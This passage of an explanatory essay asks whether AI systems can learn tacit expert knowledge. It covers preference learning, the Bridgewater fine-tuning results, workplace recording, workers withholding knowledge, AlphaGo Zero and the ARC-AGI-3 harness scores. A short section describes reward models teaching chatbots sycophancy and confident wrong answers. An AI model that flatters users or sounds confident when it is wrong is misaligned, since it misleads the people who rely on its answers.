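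Retrieval can also return outdated documents. Phan and Nguyen tested seven small models that had not learned about the reform of Vietnam's provinces. Given a passage from after the reform, the models answered 71% to 98% of questions correctly. When they also received a passage from before it, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated, and adding the date of each passage helped by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that had already learned about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time. Most of the five were probably also more capable in general, so their prior knowledge may not fully explain the difference.

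Search helps only if the system uses it. Phan and Nguyen gave six models a tool that returned the current date. Without step-by-step reasoning or an instruction to use the tool, five of the six never used it. A model has little reason to look up a fact if nothing indicates that the fact has changed, so a developer may need to make the software search before every answer.

Search helps with a change in language or norms only after someone has described the change in writing. A filter could then use search to find that the phrase is now often an insult, but not to find which of today's 1,000 messages are hostile. Before anyone has written about the new meaning, only the people who use or receive the phrase can explain it. Epic's sepsis model could not have used search at all, because it calculates risk only from data in patients' records.

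## What do human feedback and expert labels add?

Labelling a few messages can reveal that a phrase has become an insult. Developers also ask people to compare a chatbot's answers, grade its essays and label documents as a specialist would. People can sometimes judge work they could not do themselves, so their feedback may convey knowledge missing from both interviews and records of behaviour.

### Learning from comparisons

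Suppose a developer wants a model to write tactful emails. She can have the model write two versions of an email and ask someone which is more tactful. If she tried to write rules for tact instead, she would run into the same trouble as the builders of expert systems, and she might not find enough tactful emails for the model to imitate.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a practical way of training neural networks. The method trains two models, an agent that acts and a reward model that predicts how people will judge the agent's behaviour. People watch two short clips of the agent and say which is better, that both are equally good, or that they can't compare them. Training adjusts the reward model to predict these choices, and the agent to get higher scores from the reward model. People then compare clips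 of the agent's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody could watch all of it. The reward model scores everything the agent does, so people had to judge less than 1% of it.

The reward model gives each clip a number, its reward. If clips A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

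The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1.1 gives 75%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings is turned into a chance of winning in the same way.

As in next-token prediction, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If the reward model gave A a probability of 75%, the penalty is 0.29 if the person chose A and 1.39 if they chose B. When the person chose B, the training program also moves the two rewards closer together.

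People sometimes click on the wrong clip, even when the right choice is obvious. If the reward model had given the chosen clip a probability of only 0.01%, the penalty for that slip would be 9.2, which could distort the rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then never goes above 95% or below 5%, which limits the penalty for a slip to about 3.

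The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. Developers now train chatbots in much the same way, using pairs of written answers instead of clips.

### The simulated backflip

The best-known result of this early work is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. Members of the team taught it by comparing 900 pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, in less than an hour.

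Almost anyone can recognise a backflip, but it would be very hard for a person to demonstrate one by controlling the motors of a one-legged robot, so there was no expert behaviour to imitate. The main advantage of learning from human comparisons over learning from recorded behaviour is that the judge only has to recognise a good result.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to write a rule that would reward behaviour such as a backflip. But *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-written reward from Christiano's team that increased with the number of backflips the robot did in a given time. Rewarding a backflip with a formula is therefore awkward but possible.

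The people also supplied very little information. Each comparison had four possible answers, so it conveyed at most two bits, and 900 comparisons conveyed at most 1,800 bits, enough to store 225 typed characters. The judgements indicated which attempts were closer to a backflip, but the robot had to learn how to move by practising in the simulator.

Training on human judgement sometimes worked better than training on a game's score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that starts by moving at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points to learn from. The people comparing clips tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better than a similar one trained on the score. On most of the other Atari games, human comparisons were about as useful as perfectly accurate computer-generated ones, or slightly less useful. Christiano and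 colleagues suggest that they were sometimes less useful because people made mistakes, judged inconsistently with one another and worked at an uneven pace.

### Teaching a model what investors want to read

Professional work, unlike a backflip, may need judges with years of experience. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes an experiment by Sarah Su and colleagues at Bridgewater, an American investment firm. They wanted a model to sort through the documents that the firm's investors receive every day.

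They chose six tasks. In three, the model had to judge relevance: whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. In two others, it had to find where the boilerplate, or standard repeated text, begins in a document or an email. In the sixth, it had to decide whether a research document contained any one-off analysis among its boilerplate, and find the last page of that analysis.

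Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain their decisions. For example, they judged an article about Donald Trump insisting that Greenland is his to be irrelevant, but one about American shares falling after he threatened new tariffs on China to be relevant, although both involve geopolitics.

Su's team first gave several Gemini, Claude and GPT models a prompt that only stated each task. The team's experts then wrote fuller instructions and suggested changing some of the questions. For example, a small company's first sale of shares is financial news, but it is too minor to interest an investor who follows whole economies. The models did better when they could sort articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant.

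Finally, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, on labeled documents. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks.

| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude and GPT models, average | Plain prompt | about 50% |
| Gemini, Claude and GPT models, average | Experts' instructions | mid-70s |
| Best of these models | Best prompts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | Before fine-tuning | 44.8% |
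| Qwen3-235B | Standard fine-tuning | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Improved fine-tuning | 84.7% |

The fine-tuned model made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best of the others and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. It was also the only one to pass 80%, which the investors considered the minimum for a system they could trust in daily work.

Better prompts raised average accuracy by about 25 points, and fine-tuning then added 6.5 points to the best prompted result. Roughly 70% to 80% of the total improvement therefore came from instructions that the experts could state once somebody asked them. Thinking Machines' article nevertheless presents the result as a success for knowledge that experts can't put into words, on the grounds that a prompt can convey only what they can say, whereas fine-tuning lets the model develop its own judgement from their labels. O'Connor, in *Why would you agree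 to train an AI that replaces you?*, goes further and says that better prompts didn't work, which the 25-point gain contradicts.

Even the last 6.5 points may not all come from tacit knowledge. With standard fine-tuning, the Qwen model did worse than the best prompted model. To reach 84.7%, the team also had to alternate between the tasks, change the formula for updating the parameters, and penalise the model for drifting too far from its best earlier version. Leaving out any one of these changes lowered accuracy to between 72% and 75%. The labels were necessary, but much of the result depended on how the team used them. Some of what the model learned from them may also have been simple conventions that an expert could have stated if asked, such as whether a disclaimer's heading counts as boilerplate.

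### Who supplies the labels?

Bridgewater's team first bought labels from outside companies whose workers were not investment experts. Models trained on these labels performed poorly. The team then read the models' step-by-step reasoning and realised that many of the labels were wrong.

Having experts relabel every document would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the non-experts' labels and tested it on the same documents. They sent a document to an expert when the model's answer differed from the label. A model can usually reproduce the labels it was trained on, so a mismatch suggests that the case is difficult or the label is wrong. If the non-experts marked nine similar articles as irrelevant and a tenth as relevant by mistake, the model would likely call the tenth irrelevant, and an expert would check it.

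Sending experts the cases where model and label disagree finds mistakes that are out of line with the rest of the data, but it is less likely to find a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If the non-experts marked every small share sale as relevant, the model would learn to do the same, and those cases would not be sent to the experts. A developer can reduce this risk by also sending experts a random sample of the cases where model and label agree.

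"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with Bridgewater's own investors, not whether the documents they chose led to better investments. The article also doesn't report how often two of the investors agree with each other. If they agree on 85% of documents, the fine-tuned model already agrees with them about as often as they agree with one another, but if they agree on 98%, it still falls well short.

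Both organisations behind the article benefit from its conclusion. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the tool that the team used for fine-tuning. Bridgewater's own version, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, says that the firm aims to build an "artificial investor" that can match or exceed its human experts. The results cover only data that Bridgewater could release, although Bridgewater reports the same pattern on other tasks. The GPT models that the article names are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Su and colleagues found that newer models were improving only slowly on these tasks, but nobody has published results for the latest ones.

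### What judges can't see or don't agree on

Feedback can have the same gaps as other data because judges can respond only to what they are shown. The usual scoring of simulated robots includes a penalty for using too much force in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from their tests because people can't see such forces in a video, and so could not have taught the robot to avoid them. Similarly, a doctor who reviews a model's treatment decisions from the files alone can't consider whether a patient was pale, since the files don't record it.

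Feedback also goes out of date, as other records do, because it reflects the time when people gave it. This can happen even during training, because the agent begins to do things that no judge has seen. Christiano's team tested this by collecting comparisons only at the start. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same rally went on and on. The reward model had apparently learned from the early comparisons that losing a point is bad, but not that the aim is to score. People who had seen these rallies could have corrected this.

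A related problem is that judges may prefer an answer for the wrong reasons. For example, a judge who doesn't know tax law may choose a confident wrong answer to a tax question over a cautious correct one. The reward model then learns to score confidence highly, and the chatbot learns to sound confident. Judges may also favour answers that flatter them or agree with their opinions, and researchers call the resulting habit in chatbots sycophancy. The tutoring experiment may offer a mild example, since replies with explicit praise scored highly, though a language model did the scoring.

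Experts can help here because they are more likely to notice that a pleasing answer is wrong. But they are scarce, and on many questions they don't agree either. The formula for comparisons hides such disagreement. Suppose 100 people each compare answers A and B once, and 75 choose A. The reward model will learn to score A about 1.1 higher than B. It would learn the same difference whether everyone slightly preferred A and had a 75% chance of choosing it, or three-quarters of the people always chose A and the rest always chose B.

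If everyone slightly prefers A, the chatbot should usually give A. If people are divided, it should perhaps find out which sort of person it is talking to. If the 25 who chose B were the only ones to notice a mistake in A, it should give B. A chatbot trained to maximise reward will tend to give A in all three cases. Developers can record who made each choice and train separate reward models for different groups, but this requires them to know which differences between people matter.

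### Recording people at work

Labeling takes up experts' time, so some companies try to record them as they work. La Nación's *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana* describes how the Dutch start-up Monumental, which makes bricklaying robots, began by interviewing bricklayers. They often gave vague answers, such as that they had always done it that way. Hours of video then showed that they vibrate the hand slightly when pressing a brick into the mortar. This pushes mortar into the brick's pores and strengthens the bond, so the company built the movement into its robots.

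Meta tried something similar with office work in April 2026, when it announced that it would record how its employees use their computers. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots from staff in the United States. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that such agents need real examples of people clicking buttons and using dropdown menus.

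Anyone could explain how to use a dropdown menu, but hardly anyone has a reason to write it down in detail. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and an obvious remedy is to record people using the menu. A log of clicks is much less informative about judgement, because it leaves out context such as a colleague's warning about a supplier.

Employees also resisted the programme. Mathur's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that they could not opt out at first, and that more than 1,800 signed a petition against it. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month, TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became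 visible* (2026) reported that the company had halted the programme after an engineer discovered that staff across the company could access the data, including private conversations.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but did not say whether it had trained any models on the data. The episode is evidence that companies want such records, but not that the records are useful.

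### Asking the people who know

Experts can also help correct an existing system. O'Connor reports that Ford rehired veteran engineers because its automated quality systems were not working well enough. She writes that the engineers' job was to train the systems to do better, although many people took the rehiring as a victory for humans over machines. She gives no figures for how much the systems improved, or details of what the engineers taught them.

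Language models can also conduct the interviews. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that finds out what the columns in a company's data table mean. It starts with the table's name, the column names and a chart of who reports to whom. It questions junior employees first and moves on to anyone they recommend. After each exchange, it updates its description of the table, scores the description from 0 to 10, and lists what is still missing.

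The researchers tested the agent in 864 simulations of companies with different sizes and structures. At the start of each, one employee knew everything about the table. The facts then spread between colleagues like a disease that becomes less infectious over time, so many people ended up knowing a little. The agent recovered the complete description in 94.9% of the simulations. It could do this without speaking to the original specialist, by combining what other people had learned.

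However, language models also played the employees. Each fact in the simulation was already in words, and an employee who knew it could pass it on. Real employees may be busy or reluctant or, like the early builders of the TEA laser, may not realise they know something useful. The simulations therefore test how well an agent can find scattered knowledge that people can state, but not whether it can learn what they can't state, which was the difficulty that held up expert systems.

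A patient interviewer might still get further than those developers did. Bridgewater's investors got stuck when explaining their decisions, but their written instructions were very useful. An automated interviewer could also ask a new question whenever a model makes a mistake, which would have taken a human interviewer too much time.

### What workers know and could withhold

Many workers believe they know a lot that their employers have never recorded. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers about expertise that is missing from their employer's documents and training materials, and that the employer might lose if they left. In areas such as dealing with clients, communication, project management and data analysis, more than 80% said they had "some" or "a lot" of this expertise, and at least 40% said "a lot". Work-related information was also in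 the personal emails or chats of 59% of workers, and in the personal AI account histories of 60%.

These figures rely on people's own estimates, and people may overrate how much their employer would miss them. The figures also cover only gaps in the employer's records, and a model may still know some of what is missing. A worker may have communication skills that her company has never documented, but a language model can learn a great deal about communication from other people's writing. It is much less likely to know what a particular client said on the phone last week.

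The researchers then tested whether people become less willing to share when they find out how AI systems learn. Each participant watched one of two short videos about AI at work. Both described what AI could do, but only one explained that companies can train it on records of employees doing their jobs. Afterwards, participants said whether they would record a demonstration of their skills, document their work in detail or accept more monitoring. Those who had relevant personal messages or AI histories also said whether they would share any of them.

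Cullen and colleagues combined the refusals into an index of withholding, which was 35% higher among those who had seen the video about training. This group also scored 19% higher on an index of whether they said they would slow down or avoid monitored systems if their employer was watching, but that difference was not statistically significant.

People may not do what they say they would, so the researchers used the fact that all the participants earned money from online surveys, a job that AI could also take over. They asked each participant for permission to use their answers to develop an AI system that responds to surveys. Most people agreed, and the video reduced willingness by only about 3%, which was on the edge of statistical significance. People who had seen the video also asked for $13 more to take part in a long follow-up survey, but this difference could easily be due to chance.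 It shrank to $4 when the researchers reminded participants that others might do the job for less.

A later version of the study, a March 2026 draft with 971 participants, found a stronger effect, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. The researchers offered each participant $10 for their past survey data. Among those who had seen the video about training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. This is better evidence than the earlier answers about intentions, because people who refused gave up money. But survey answers are much less personal than expertise built up over a career, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary jobs.

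Cullen and colleagues argue that withholding can be rational, and use a simple model of wage bargaining to explain why. Let θ be what a worker produces, α what an AI system trained on past records could produce in her place, and γ her share of the difference that she makes. Her wage is then

w = γ × max(θ − α, 0)

Suppose a worker produces 100 and her wage is half of what the firm would lose if she left. Without AI, she earns 50. If an AI system can produce 60 without her, the firm would lose only 40, so her wage falls to 20. By keeping some of her knowledge out of the records, she could limit the system's output without her to 30 and earn 35. But this may also make her less productive today, and if many workers do it, the firm ends up with a poor AI system. In some versions of the model, both the firm and its workers are worse off than without AI.

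About 70% of participants asked liked the idea of owning their work data individually and being able to sell it. Cullen and colleagues warn that individual ownership could hurt workers. If a worker's colleague has much the same knowledge, the firm can buy the colleague's data instead, which lowers the price of her data and weakens her position in later wage negotiations. In their model, workers do better if they own the data together and bargain as a group, because the firm then can't make them compete with each other.

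People may hold back their knowledge for reasons other than money. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) points out that even people who want AI to improve may doubt that it will apply their knowledge with enough sensitivity to context. Others may object to losing control of their knowledge. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) notes that whatever workers have put into a company's AI systems may stay in use after they leave, although they keep their own judgement.

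O'Connor concludes that companies can't train bespoke systems without their employees' consent and active help. That claim is too strong for recordings. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 75% of American firms collected data on their workers through monitoring tools, and 90% of those firms did not let workers opt out. O'Connor's claim applies better to labels and explanations. Without an investor's help, an employer can record which articles she opens, but only she can explain why she skipped the others, and she can easily give a careless answer.

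## Can a model learn by its own trial and error what no record contains?

A program can learn chess by playing against itself. It tries moves, finds out who won and plays a little differently next time, without needing an employee to label or explain anything. The simulated robot that learned to do a backflip also practised, but people had to judge its attempts. If the result alone shows whether an attempt worked, a model could in principle discover things nobody has recorded, including things nobody knows.

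### Learning from results

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happened, and adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. It may repeat this loop millions of times.

The formula is close to the one for imitation. A model that imitates people receives a penalty of −log p(a), where p(a) is the probability it gave to the action a person took. One of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning applies the same penalty to the model's own action and multiplies it by the reward R:

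L = −R log p(a)

If R is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, lowering L makes the actions in won games more likely and those in lost games less likely. A single game is weak evidence, because a player can win despite a bad move. But over thousands of games, bad moves are followed by losses more often than good moves are, so the small adjustments together make bad moves less likely.

A system can also learn some things by acting that it can't learn from records. If a doctor treated every pale patient, the files don't show whether the treatment works, but a system could find out by treating some pale patients and not others. Few hospitals would let it experiment on patients this freely, though, and someone would still have to tell it which patients are pale.

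### Go without human games

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Professionals often rely on a sense of good shape that they find hard to explain. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves of human experts, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

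AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that looks at a position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move in training, the program explored possible continuations 1,600 times, which took about 0.4 seconds. At each step of a continuation, it followed the move with the highest

Q + c p √N_total / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_total is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so most of the 1,600 tries go to moves that keep leading to high-value positions.

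The share of tries that each move received gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own. When the game was over, the program applied the rules to find the winner, and recorded z = 1 for positions in which the eventual winner was to move and z = −1 for the others. Training then adjusted the network to lower

(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The first part moves the predicted result towards the real one. The second moves the network's first impression of a position towards what the search concluded. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the search spent 60% of its tries on it. After training, the network will rate such moves higher from the start, so the next search can spend its time on better continuations.

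After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later shifted toward variations that were previously unknown.

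Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict expert moves from human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Practice had taught AlphaGo Zero to win rather than to play as people do. That helps in Go, but it would be a drawback in a task where the right answer depends on what people do, such as choosing the more polite of two greetings.

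Three features of Go made this possible. The rules are fixed and were built into the program, which used them in every search to work out the position after each move. The result is clear, because every game has a winner. And practice is unlimited, since a lost game uses only computing time. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. Go also has no hidden context, because both players see the whole board.

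### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that the same approach could work far beyond games. They claim that models trained on human data are approaching a limit in mathematics, coding and science, because developers have used up most of the good data or soon will, and because new theorems and technologies are not in the data at all. They expect agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead, over months or years rather than in short conversations. Their early example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

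Silver and Sutton also criticise rewards based on human judgement, because an expert usually judges an action before its consequences are known. Someone who rates a cake recipe by reading it may reject an unusual one that would have tasted good, and a model trained on these ratings will learn to avoid it. If someone eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, the reward is based on a consequence, and they call it grounded. Other grounded rewards include exam results for a language tutor and measured strength for a program that designs materials.

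A user will rarely want an agent to maximise a single measurement, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that sets the reward to suit the user's goal. If she asks to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, then change the mixture when she says how satisfied she is. The agent would then learn largely on its own, guided by a little human feedback.

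The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain which observations should count as rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. If the user's resting heart rate improves while her sleep gets worse, someone has to decide whether she is better off. A good trainer might know, but might not be able to explain how. In such cases, choosing the reward requires the tacit knowledge that experience was supposed to replace.

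### Judgements that nobody can score

Much professional judgement has no result that a program could check. A doctor who tells a family that a patient has died may do it well or badly, but no measurement shows which, and she can't repeat the conversation with different wording to compare. Other decisions have results, but they come late and only once. A manager who hires one of two candidates may need a year to see whether the choice was good, and will never see how the other would have done.

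Such results are also few. As with the biased coins, distinguishing a success rate of 70% from one of 80% takes at least 122 results. A manager who hires three people a year would need about 40 years to collect that many, and by then the job would have changed. A developer could let a model practise on simulated employees, but a simulation can only include reactions that its makers or their data captured.

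Silver and Sutton acknowledge part of this problem. They write that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded in simulations with precise rewards but did not carry over to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. They think it will carry over once AI systems have richer connections to the world. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, makes the narrower claim that present reasoning models can automate work in a field if they already know enough about it and the field provides an exact check of whether an answer is correct. Programming often meets both conditions, but hiring has no such check.

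People also have few results to learn from, however. A manager with ten years' experience may have hired only 30 people, so most of her judgement must come from other sources, such as colleagues, or be less reliable than she thinks. The lack of checkable results is a good reason to doubt that trial and error alone can teach such judgement to a manager or a model.

### Games without instructions

AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go, but ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can discover rules by acting. It consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them private so that developers can't prepare for them. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

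The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid anything that resembled an existing game. Players need to understand only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, fall or block one another. The first level is easy and teaches the main mechanism, and later levels combine several mechanisms. At launch, the models were told little more than that they were playing a game and should try to win.

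A player's score depends on how many actions it takes. If a typical successful human needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap for models that are much faster than people. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1%, and one that takes 20 gets 25%. This makes trying everything at random nearly worthless. Later levels count for more, and a level that the model doesn't finish scores zero.

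The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. That figure results from how it chose them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two completed every level on their first attempt. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. People without special training can therefore work out each game, but an average person would score below 100%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at launch, with a score of 0.50%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. The first published scores, reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, were slightly different and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the lead with 0.37%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

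In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the same figures at the end of October.

### What the model could remember

The two setups use different harnesses, the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's chosen action back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and OpenAI's software condenses the history when it gets too long (compaction). The table gives some of Astra's scores on the same private games at different reasoning levels.

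| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

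Sol had also gained from a better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests. Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and use compaction.

A harness can also contain hints, which would make a high score much less impressive. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter differs because it uses general settings that OpenAI offers for any task. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, considers such settings fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

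With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't succeed by trying everything. It kept notes on where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions to take next, in a shorthand it made up during the game. No training document stated the rules of these private games, so Astra had to discover them by acting.

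It may still have practised on similar games. AI companies could have built thousands of lookalikes once the format was public, and the foundation suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of its test. One check is Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where Claude Opus 5 improved on Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. The creator of Witness says this pattern fits training on the genre, although it can't show what Anthropic did. Such training might also have raised Astra's score.

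ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed goals and are deterministic, so repeating an action in the same situation always produces the same result. Customers and colleagues are not this predictable, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could learn an office's unwritten rules by trial and error.

### Learning on the job

Astra keeps what it learns about a game in its notes and retained reasoning, not in its parameters. Unless the software saves them, another copy that plays the same game later will have to start again. By contrast, an employee who has worked out how to do something usually still knows it the next day.

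The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers language models' inability to keep learning on the job a major obstacle to automating office work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes trying for over a hundred hours to get models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things themselves and thinking about what his audience likes, but the models did not improve this way. One model did start to make good suggestions when he wrote an essay with it and kept correcting its paragraphs, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned about his style.

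Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt and then writing instructions for the next. No student will play well from reading the instructions, however good they get. Patel thinks users have no other way to teach a model, because fine-tuning with reinforcement learning would require someone to build a practice environment for every small part of an editor's job.

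The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because a saxophone student has to turn written instructions into movements of breath and fingers. A model that tidies transcripts works in text, and it can read every correction its user has made if the software keeps them. But Patel also gives an example from programming, where text should work best. The coding assistant Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of their session left out the reason for the change.

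Astra's results are evidence for both sides. At maximum effort, it scored 98.6% when it kept its reasoning and 62.7% when it had only its own notes. This supports Patel's view that a written summary can lose much of what a model has worked out. But Astra also learned unfamiliar games faster than most people without any change to its parameters, and it scored nearly perfectly despite compaction. However, these games take people minutes, while Patel's editors improved over months.

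Notes can also preserve mistakes, and some of the guides that agents wrote for themselves on SkillsBench did. Guides that an automatic method repeatedly improved worked much better, so how useful notes are seems to depend on whether something corrects them.

### Why not just change the parameters?

The alternative to notes is to keep training the model as it works. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. This happens because the same parameters serve many purposes, and training on new examples does nothing to protect the old abilities. The news model that Lazaridou and colleagues kept updating had this problem.

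A program with two parameters can show this. Suppose it estimates café bills by adding a price for coffee to a price for a roll. It was first trained only on £6 bills for one of each, which set both prices at £3. It is then trained on £4 bills for coffee alone. This raises the coffee price to £4 but leaves the roll at £3, because the new bills include no rolls. The program now estimates the new bills correctly, but its estimate for a coffee and a roll has risen from £6 to £7.

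The program could represent both facts, since prices of £4 for coffee and £2 for a roll fit all the bills. It would have found these prices if it had trained on old and new bills together. Mixing in old examples is a common remedy for forgetting, but a person who corrects a chatbot at work doesn't have its original training data.

AlphaGo Zero kept learning for 40 days, and Silver and colleagues saw no catastrophic forgetting in a separate three-day run. Its training had safeguards that most jobs lack. Each round drew on the latest 500,000 games, and a new version of the network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games between them. A company that updated a model every evening could also test it before using it the next morning, but only on abilities it had a good test for.

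Bridgewater's fine-tuned model shows that changing parameters can work for professional judgement. Its accuracy depended partly on alternating between tasks and penalising drift from its best earlier version, both of which plausibly protect against forgetting. But specialists planned this training and experts supplied the labels, whereas Patel's editors improved without anyone organising their learning.

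AI companies have put much of their effort into teaching skills before release. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of firms that build environments where AI models practice using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that people don't need to rehearse every program they might use, and that such preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. This underrates preparation, since people also go to school before they start work. But practice before release can't teach what one client prefers or how one office works, because the model encounters these only after release.

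Patel expects the problem to be solved eventually, and in 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 models would be able to learn any office job as well as a person does. Copies of a model could then combine what each had learned more completely than any group of employees can. If a thousand managers each hired three people a year with the help of such a model, it would be involved in 122 hires in about two weeks, while a single manager would take about 40 years to make that many. It would still take a year to learn how those hires turned out, and the firms may not agree on what makes a good employee.

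## Can hands-on skill be captured in data?

Bricklayers do much of their work by feel, while hiring managers and podcast editors work mostly with words, which software can store. One example of bricklayers' somatic (bodily) tacit knowledge is a slight vibration of the hand, which Monumental discovered from video alone and built into its bricklaying robots.

The record has to cover how the walls were built as well as the finished walls. La Nación points out that a wall embodies its builders' skill, but someone could look at thousands of walls without discovering the best way to build one.

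The video showed that bricklayers vibrate their hands, but not how hard they press or how the mortar feels when a brick is properly in place. Engineers can look for the right pressure by trying several and testing how well the bricks stick, but only once they know the movement matters.

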